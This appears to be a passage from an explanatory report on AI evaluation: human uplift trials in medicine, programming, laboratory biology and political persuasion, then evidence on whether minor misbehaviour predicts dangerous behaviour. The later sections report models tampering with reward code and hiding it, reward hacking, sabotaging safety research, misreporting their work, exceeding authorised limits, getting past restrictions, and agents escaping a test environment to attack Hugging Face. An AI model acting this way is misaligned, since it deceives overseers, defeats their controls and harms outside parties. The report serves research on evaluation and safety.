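If people often fail at these steps, a better model makes little difference. In an invented example, users give the model the information it needs 70% of the time, the model then answers correctly 95% of the time, users accept a correct answer 60% of the time, and they carry it out properly 80% of the time. The chance that a user succeeds by this route is

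0.70 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80 ≈ 32%

A benchmark measures only the model's 95% accuracy. Raising that accuracy to 100% would increase the result to about 34%, while a model that explained itself well enough for users to accept 90% of its correct answers would increase it to 48%.

### How a trial measures uplift

Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with the tools they already had, such as a search engine or a textbook. Some people would succeed without the model, so researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use it. A randomised trial assigns people to the groups by chance. If participants chose their own group, the keenest or most skilled might all pick the model, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of their enthusiasm or skill from the model's help.

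The comparison group should have the tools people would really use, because almost any model looks impressive next to nothing at all. Researchers should also fix the outcome in advance and, where possible, keep the assessors from knowing who had the model. They usually report the result as one of two ratios:

risk ratio = success rate with the model / success rate without it

odds ratio = odds of success with the model / odds of success without it

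The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the success rate. Suppose 14 people in 100 succeed with the model and 10 in 100 succeed without it. The risk ratio is 1.4 and the odds ratio is about 1.47. The standard 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.65 to 3, so the model might triple people's chances or lower them. Trials of very hard tasks often produce intervals this wide because few people in either group succeed.

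### Medical advice in users' hands

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name possible conditions. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care, and four others listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

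The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The comparison group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the comparison group.

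In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out details the model needed. Users also chose among the models' suggestions only slightly better than if they had picked at random. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers were correct.

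Inconsistent advice, an everyday reliability problem, made the results worse. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a scenario in which fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. They then replaced the participants with simulated patients played by another language model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did well on different scenarios than people did.

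The participants read about an illness they did not have, and the models date from 2024. Newer models probably have more medical knowledge, but a lack of it was not the main problem here. A model that asked users better questions, as a doctor does, might help them more than one with a higher exam score.

### Programmers who felt faster

METR has reason to study ordinary programming for more than office productivity, because AI that makes programmers faster may also speed up the development of more powerful AI. A trial of everyday programming can therefore be evidence about a catastrophic risk.

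*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. Randomising tasks instead of people lets researchers compare each programmer's work with and without AI, which helps when the group is this small.

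Tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers adjusted for this. Beforehand, the programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted cuts, of 39% among those in economics and 38% among those in machine learning.

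Unreliable output probably explains part of the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also knew a lot about their projects that nobody had written down. Benchmarks leave out much of this. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that AI agents working alone could often write the core code a task needed but left out tests or documentation that the projects required. The researchers caution that AI might speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

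METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the newcomers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR calls these figures very weak evidence and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

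A trial can understate how much time AI saves if programmers hold back the tasks it helps with most. In a hypothetical case, a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the others, so the true saving is 25%. If the programmer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show a saving of only about 8%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis, estimates a speed-up of about 20% after allowing for missing tasks and programmers, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure.

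### Novices in a laboratory

Dangerous-capability evaluators have found the same gap between scores and results. By mid-2025, leading models were outscoring experts on virology questions, and many people worried that a novice with a chatbot could soon do the practical work too.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. From June to August 2025, they ran a trial in a physical laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had objectives but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to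 use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) succeeded at all three core tasks, the main outcome, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio of 0.79 shows no sign of uplift, but its 95% interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, doesn't rule out that models more than double a novice's chances.

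The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on tasks this hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of at least some benefit is 85.5%. (The interval's upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) This is weaker evidence than the main result because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

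For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the 6.6% success rate by 1.32 would give about 87 successes per thousand novices instead of 66. The upper limit would give about 155. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many people would try and how much harm one success could do.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked stages. In cell culture, a routine skill in biology laboratories, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but excluding those who dropped out weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.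 The researchers collected these figures to assess a threat, but a university that teaches laboratory skills could also learn from them.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why question tests overstated how much the models would help. Experts write the questions in technical language and can usually spot a bad answer, while novices may not know what to ask or when the model is wrong. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, an ordinary accuracy failure that limited a dangerous capability. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to choose the right ones.

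Participants may also have used the models poorly. Those who used them most were no more successful at cell culture, and 40% never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hands-on skills are easier to learn by watching.

The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. A determined attacker might be better at using models or have specialised biology software. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would first have to set up.

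### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much greater uplift when novices did biology tasks entirely on a computer. The tasks came from eight benchmarks and ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times. The researchers describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

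On a virology question test, novices with models averaged 27.7%, novices without them 5.1%, and experts without them 22.2%. The test requires only written answers, which a model can supply in full. In a laboratory, someone with a good written answer must still do the work by hand, over weeks, and notice when it goes wrong.

CSIS points to the same contrast. In one study, the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology task were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a model as for people with only the internet. The study measured the quality of the plans, and nobody carried them out.

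The comparison group's resources also affected the result. When Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key published paper for one long virology task, the uplift disappeared. People scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without them. A missing instruction and some model refusals complicate this result, but it suggests that much of the help on such tasks may come from finding the right source.

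Even on computer-based tasks, users often got worse results with the models than the models achieved alone. On a molecular biology test, novices using models scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the assisted novices did better, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model alone, although a few participants had discovered that the questions were available online.

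The study also recorded participants' confidence, which is useful for judging everyday reliability. Novices who said they were 100% sure scored about 45% on average with models and about 35% without them. The models therefore improved people's calibration but left them badly overconfident.

The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Only 57 people took part. Ten alternated between working with and without models, and the other 47 typically did one task each. Most of those who answered the written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for doing well, so they had less reason to persist than an attacker or a worried patient. The uplift is large enough that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it, but its exact size is uncertain.

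### Persuasion and accuracy in the same conversations

Comparing a medical trial with a biology trial can only show that similar problems occur in both. An experiment on political persuasion comes closer to testing the link between the two kinds of evaluation, because it measured a potentially dangerous capability and an everyday reliability problem in the same conversations.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to change the minds of British adults on 707 political issues. A total of 76,977 people took part. They rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between the people the models tried to persuade and a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers then used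 a model with web search to check the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims made by the persuading models. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. What happened to accuracy when persuasion increased depended on the cause of the increase.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, points | Effect on share of accurate claims, points |
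|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training, same chat training | +1.83 | Higher |
| Further training on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Choosing each reply with a program that predicts persuasiveness | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 on average | −16 in the newer GPT-4o |

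Larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate, as we would expect if general capability drives both. But most of the methods that made a given model more persuasive also made it less accurate. A persuasion score can therefore go with high or low accuracy, so evaluators need to know how a developer achieved the score before they can infer anything about accuracy. A drop in accuracy after an update could also be a reason to run a persuasion test, though it is far from proof that the model has become more persuasive.

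The likely explanation is the number of claims. Models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with information, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When models made more claims, a larger share of them also tended to be inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

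The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. Conditions with more false claims also weren't more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A developer who eliminated the errors might therefore make a model more honest without making it less persuasive.

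In a companion study, models also persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence, not all of it accurate, according to *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*, an announcement of both studies. In all three countries studied, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. An everyday test of political bias might look for this difference, although the models in the study were arguing for a side, not answering neutral questions.

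For the same reason, the accuracy figures from Hackenburg and colleagues don't show how often a model will mislead someone who simply asks it a question. The persuasion figures may not apply to ordinary life either. The participants were paid survey-takers who talked to the model for nine minutes on average, and few people may choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for that long.

### What carries over from one field to another

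The size of an effect in one of these trials doesn't predict its size in other settings. A hospital can't use the 1.42 figure from the biology laboratory to predict how much a chatbot will help its patients, and a biosecurity agency can't conclude from the medical trial that models are useless to attackers. METR's programmers already knew their projects well, so they had little to learn from a model. Novices have more to learn but are worse at spotting a model's mistakes. The medical participants earned £2.25 each, while an attacker might spend months on a plan and pay for expert help.

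The warning about scores from tests without real users does carry over, and such scores can be too high or too low. In medicine and the biology laboratory, they overstated how much people would benefit. In persuasion, a test without conversation would have understated the danger. People who talked to GPT-4o changed their views 41% more than people who read a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

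Researchers can also use trial methods from one field in another. Bean and colleagues tested the models alone on the same scenarios and then searched the conversations, so they could tell whether the model lacked an answer or the user failed to get it or use it. Biosecurity researchers could do the same with the questions that novices ask in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues recorded how far each person got, which revealed progress that a count of complete successes would have missed. Researchers could also record partial progress in trials of AI tutors or office assistants.

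People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, so it is important in any field to measure results directly. The programmers in METR's trial were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. In the laboratory trial, people with models lowered their estimates of how much the models helped, while people without models became more convinced that AI would have helped.

Evaluators from the two programmes would still need to read the same results differently. A biosecurity agency wants to know how well the most successful participants do, because a few capable attackers could cause a catastrophe. A health service also has to consider the people who do worst, since one of them might stay at home with a medical emergency.

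### How quickly the results go out of date

Trials with people take months to plan, run and publish. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published the results in February 2026. GPT-5 came out two weeks before the laboratory trial ended, so the participants did most of their work with older models.

Even a small update can change how persuasive a model is. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version from seven months earlier. By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with a hundred times more computing power would add about 3.2 points. A persuasion trial on the older version would have been a poor guide to the newer one, even though both were called GPT-4o.

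Participants also change as they learn to write better prompts and get used to relying on AI, so researchers may eventually struggle to find anyone willing to work without it. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, tasks that the researchers choose, and studies of how programmers work outside a trial. Each option has a drawback. For instance, if the researchers choose the tasks, programmers can't hold back the ones that AI is good at, but the tasks may be less like their real work.

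Developers can still use an old trial if they compare the models it tested with the ones they want to assess. The laboratory trial suggests that the models of summer 2025 probably did not raise a novice's chance of success at a typical task by more than about 2.6 times. If a newer model is much better at recommending the right materials, or at guiding someone who doesn't know what to ask, that limit may no longer hold, and the developer would need a new trial to find out.

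## Whether small misbehaviour predicts dangerous behaviour

Trials with people measure how much a model can help someone, not what it tends to do on its own initiative. In ordinary use, models flatter users, cheat on programming tasks and take actions nobody asked for. If small faults like these were early signs of dangerous behaviour, everyday testing could give developers an easy way to detect it.

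The idea that small misbehaviour predicts dangerous behaviour combines two claims that need different evidence. The training claim is that teaching a model a small fault makes it behave worse in other ways. Researchers can test this by comparing two copies of a model trained on data that differ only in the fault. The forecasting claim is that a model that shows a small fault in testing is more likely to do something dangerous later. Testing this requires predictions made before the outcomes were known, both for models that later did something dangerous and for models that didn't.

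Either claim could be true without the other. A fault might spread widely when researchers teach it deliberately, but ordinary training might never teach it strongly enough to matter. Or cheating might predict break-ins because the same training encourages both, even if neither causes the other.

### From flattery to tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of the training claim. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game. In the first, it earned a reward for telling users what they wanted to hear about politics. In a later one, it could earn a reward by changing a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete.

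The researchers then gave the model a new task in which it could edit the program that calculated its reward. It edited the program in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A version without the earlier training never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop gaming the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

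The researchers had designed each task to lead to the next. Their result shows that a model can go from flattery to tampering, but not how often this would happen in normal training.

### Bad code and bad advice

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a single fault led to a wider range of misbehaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Nature* published a later version of *Emergent Misalignment* in January 2026.

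A comparison copy trained on secure code did not change in this way. In the original tests, neither did a copy trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. This suggests that the problem came from the apparent deception in the training data, not from the insecure code alone.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the insecure model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

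In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained copies of GPT-4o on everyday advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. When a user wanted ideas for making money quickly, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers counted a response as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or encouraged illegal or unethical acts, so factual errors alone did not count.

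Wang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model, using a tool that breaks its internal activity into features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text. One feature responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, and it was active in every misaligned model they examined. Turning it up in ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, while turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Training on bad advice may therefore push a model to imitate the kind of character who would give it, and who would behave badly on other subjects too.

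An everyday test can sometimes detect this change. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, misaligned answers rose by 13.4 percentage points on their own broad set of questions, and results on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, worsened by 19.5 points. A developer who saw truthfulness fall this sharply after fine-tuning would have good reason to check for more serious changes.

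### Cheating in realistic training

Developers are unlikely to train a product on deliberately insecure code. Reward hacking is a more realistic problem. It happens when a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process where those methods would work. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive and more willing to cooperate with malicious people. When asked to work on code for safety research, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time. The setup was partly artificial, because the researchers had supplied the methods and chosen tasks vulnerable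 to them.

When the instructions during training described exploiting the scoring as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model cheated as much as before but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This result suggests that evaluators should worry more about a model that cheats against an explicit rule than about one that takes a shortcut nobody ruled out.

Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect when they trained GPT-4o and o3-mini, a reasoning model, on examples of cheating on coding tasks. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment questions, but both became substantially more likely to deceive users about tools and to sabotage human oversight. GPT-4o also became more likely to invent facts about events after its training data ended, while o3-mini did not. A developer who ran only the main misalignment questions would have missed these changes.

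### How common the effect is

Replications with other models have produced much weaker results. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open models (which anyone can download) twice on insecure code and, for comparison, twice on secure code. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what they would do if someone betrayed them. One model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

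Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one. Larger models tended to be more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the effect. That correlation is based on only 13 models, including GPT-4o, so its standard 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.19 to 0.89. Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters (learned numbers), so a developer of large models can't rely on good results from small ones.

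The effect also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill after 8 of 40 steps, before its other behaviour changed detectably. In five of the seven runs with a significant effect, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Developers may therefore be able to prevent much of the effect if their tests can detect when it starts.

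Training on ordinary human mistakes seems to cause less misalignment than training on synthetic bad advice. Wang and colleagues trained models on real vulnerable code and on poor answers written by people. Once they excluded models that had become incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. They don't rule out that more clearly malicious human data could have a real effect.

Researchers also disagree about what the tests measure. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models trained on two sets of harmless preferences, one aesthetic and the other scatological. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of their coherent answers counted as misaligned by the usual criteria, compared with a published rate of 4.0% after training on malicious code. The paper concludes that harmless changes in training data can also cause emergent misalignment. Alternatively,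 the grading model may sometimes score crude answers as malicious. In either case, a rate of a few per cent isn't enough to show that a model has learned to be malicious.

Even the length of the training answers can affect the result. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo misalignment almost immediately, but much of this recovery disappeared once the researchers equalised the lengths of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models that misbehave at similar overall rates can do so in very different ways, and that a wrong answer may mean that training has damaged a model's knowledge rather than changed its disposition.

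Some of the variation may depend on the model before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage differs from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts its alignment scores afterwards. The training claim therefore holds for some models and some data, but a developer can't assume that every small fault will spread, or that it will spread to the behaviour that matters.

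### Faults that appear only with the right cue

A clean result on the standard questions doesn't show that the fault has gone. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked each model the standard questions, both normally and with instructions to format the answer as code. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

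| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Standard questions | Same questions, formatted as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The request for a certain format is harmless, but it resembles the training data closely enough to bring back the bad behaviour. The same thing happened when GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. It did as well on TruthfulQA as the original GPT-4o, so a general truthfulness test would not have revealed the problem.

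Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code, but Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and could still bring the misalignment back with coding cues. Both findings can be right, because Wang's team tested for recovery without such cues. Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness in some of the experiments, where instructions that only resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger the misbehaviour.

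Everyday testing with varied, realistic requests is more likely to include a cue that a short list of standard questions leaves out. But the testers would have to check the answers for serious misbehaviour as well as accuracy.

### Describing an action and taking it

Many tests of a model's values describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, often with a list of options. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) compares these questionnaires to personality tests. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people who score highly also behave in an extraverted way, and nobody has shown that AI agents' answers match their behaviour.

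In one of their examples, a model reads that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to say whether it would. An agent in a real company would receive a stream of lunch plans, fire-safety documents and emails, one of which mentions the replacement. It would have to notice on its own that it could copy itself, without a list of options to show that it faced a moral choice.

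An agent also has a wider range of actions than a model answering a questionnaire, which can only give a single answer. The agent can combine many steps that each look harmless, get feedback, and try again after a failure. The software around it may add memory and prompt it to plan, which changes how the underlying model processes the problem.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried out the same requests as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model standard safety training, which is mostly based on conversations. The model then behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. PropensityBench avoids part of this problem by testing models as agents, though its scenarios are still simulated.

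Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary and that no one yet knows whether a model's answers predict its actions. Questionnaires take little effort to run, and they might still help to rank models even if the rates they give are wrong. Researchers could test this by giving the same models both a questionnaire and the matching agent tasks. Until someone shows that the results agree, a good questionnaire score is weak evidence that an agent will stay within its instructions.

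### What testers knew before July 2026

The events of 2026 provide a small test of the forecasting claim. Outsiders did not learn of them in the order they happened.

| When it happened | Event | When OpenAI or METR made it public |
|---|---|---|
| From May | Behaviour that later led to the Hugging Face attack develops in OpenAI's research environment | 26 August |
| By about the start of July | OpenAI finds that a long-running model has acted against instructions, pauses access and later restores some of it | 20 July |
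| June | METR finds that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats more than any other public model it has tested in the same way | 26 June |
| 7–13 July | Agents cheat on a hacking evaluation, escape their test environment and attack Hugging Face | 21 July |
| Before October | GPT-6.1 Astra does badly in tests of deception and of staying within authorised limits | 28 September |

METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, but the model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests or using methods that the rules disallowed. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because little data remained for the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of these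 figures a robust measurement.

A fault in Sol that would annoy ordinary users also weakened METR's dangerous-capability evaluation of the model. METR had to rely on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. According to R&D World, OpenAI had acknowledged in its system card that the model sometimes cheated and fabricated research results.

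METR reported 11 days before the attack period began that a leading OpenAI model often broke the rules of its tests, but METR did not predict an attack on an outside company. It found the visible cheating reassuring in one respect, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR had focused on capability, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models.

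OpenAI had more direct warnings. Its paper *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI told the model to post results only to an internal channel, but it got past its restrictions and published them on a public site. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle. OpenAI acknowledges that its existing pre-deployment tests had not captured this kind of failure, which staff noticed during limited internal use.

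OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. This is some evidence that well-chosen tests can predict behaviour, although OpenAI gave no rates. It also added monitoring of whole sessions and reported no serious circumvention since restoring access. That report covered internal use, whereas the attack on Hugging Face the week before happened in a hacking evaluation with reduced safeguards.

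In a later report, OpenAI admitted that it had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that models were breaking out of test environments (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). CyberScoop dates the start of the behaviour to May and reports that OpenAI blamed alignment failures as much as security failures. These admissions weaken METR's argument that visible cheating showed good detection, but they don't refute it, because the agents' behaviour was not the power-seeking METR had in mind. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI described the models as trying to solve the evaluation, without malicious intent.

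*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the inquiry by METR and the research group Redwood. The agents found a general way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept it. The small fault and the dangerous act were therefore closely related, since cheating was a sign of more ambitious cheating by models with the skill and persistence to do real damage. The case supports much less strongly the idea that a minor fault of one kind, such as flattery, predicts a serious fault of another.

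The evidence from before and during the attack is also incomplete. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune notes, so the account of the preceding weeks comes from OpenAI. The main model in the attack was an internal one of similar scale to Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so METR's results were at best a warning about a closely related model. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Finding out would help test the training claim outside a laboratory.

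### Why one correct warning isn't enough

It is easy to find warnings after an attack, since investigators know which model to look at. To judge how good a warning cheating is, they would also need to know how many models cheated and never did anything serious. Let p be the share of models that later cause a serious incident, s the share of those that cheated in earlier tests, and f the share of all other models that cheated. The chance that a cheating model will cause an incident is

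P(incident | cheating) = p · s / [p · s + (1 − p) · f]

Suppose that 5% of models cause a serious incident and that 90% of those models cheated in testing. A model that cheated then has about a 9% chance of causing a serious incident if half of the other models also cheated, and about a 32% chance if 10% of them did. These numbers are invented, and too few serious incidents have occurred to estimate the real ones.

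Even a 9% chance may justify closer monitoring, but it would be a weak basis for predicting that a particular model will attack someone. Evaluators might improve the forecast by recording how severe the cheating was and whether the model broke an explicit rule or tried to hide what it had done.

### A warning that led to action

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October launch after internal tests showed it was more deceptive than its predecessor. The model also sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

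Nobody can tell whether this forecast was correct, because the model was never released to the public. It might have caused a serious incident, many small problems or neither. The same is true of every warning that a developer acts on, so the public record will contain more ignored warnings than successful ones.

The tests also revealed a conflict between two things users want. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but worse at staying within its limits. A test that counted only finished tasks could have recorded this as progress. Toloka's office workflows are a better template for everyday testing because they also penalise unwanted actions.

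How the earlier GPT-6 Astra compared with Sol depended on the setting. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra had drawn fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in AISI's simulated hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests.

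AISI ran the exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Still, it sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and then took it anyway. From the coding results alone, one would have expected the newer model to behave better, but in these exercises it didn't. Lower rates of misbehaviour in routine work may not carry over to tasks where breaking the rules is useful and the model has the skill to do it.

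### Which everyday faults to watch

Hallucination and bias are probably weaker predictors of dangerous behaviour than cheating and exceeding instructions. A model can state a false fact because it lacks knowledge or because its training rewarded guessing, and it can repeat a stereotype that was common in its training data. Neither requires the model to knowingly cross a limit. An agent that cheats or exceeds its instructions has already done that on a small scale, often with the same tools it would use to cause serious harm.

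The experiments on reward hacking weakly support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained two models to cheat. Both then deceived and sabotaged oversight more, but only one invented facts more often. Two models are too few to settle the question, and there is no comparable result for bias specifically.

A sudden change in hallucination or bias deserves more attention than a steady rate. The models fine-tuned on insecure code became less truthful as well as more malicious, and some praised Nazis. If a model's factual errors and prejudiced answers both rise sharply after fine-tuning, misalignment is one possible explanation, but the developer should first check whether the training damaged the model's knowledge.

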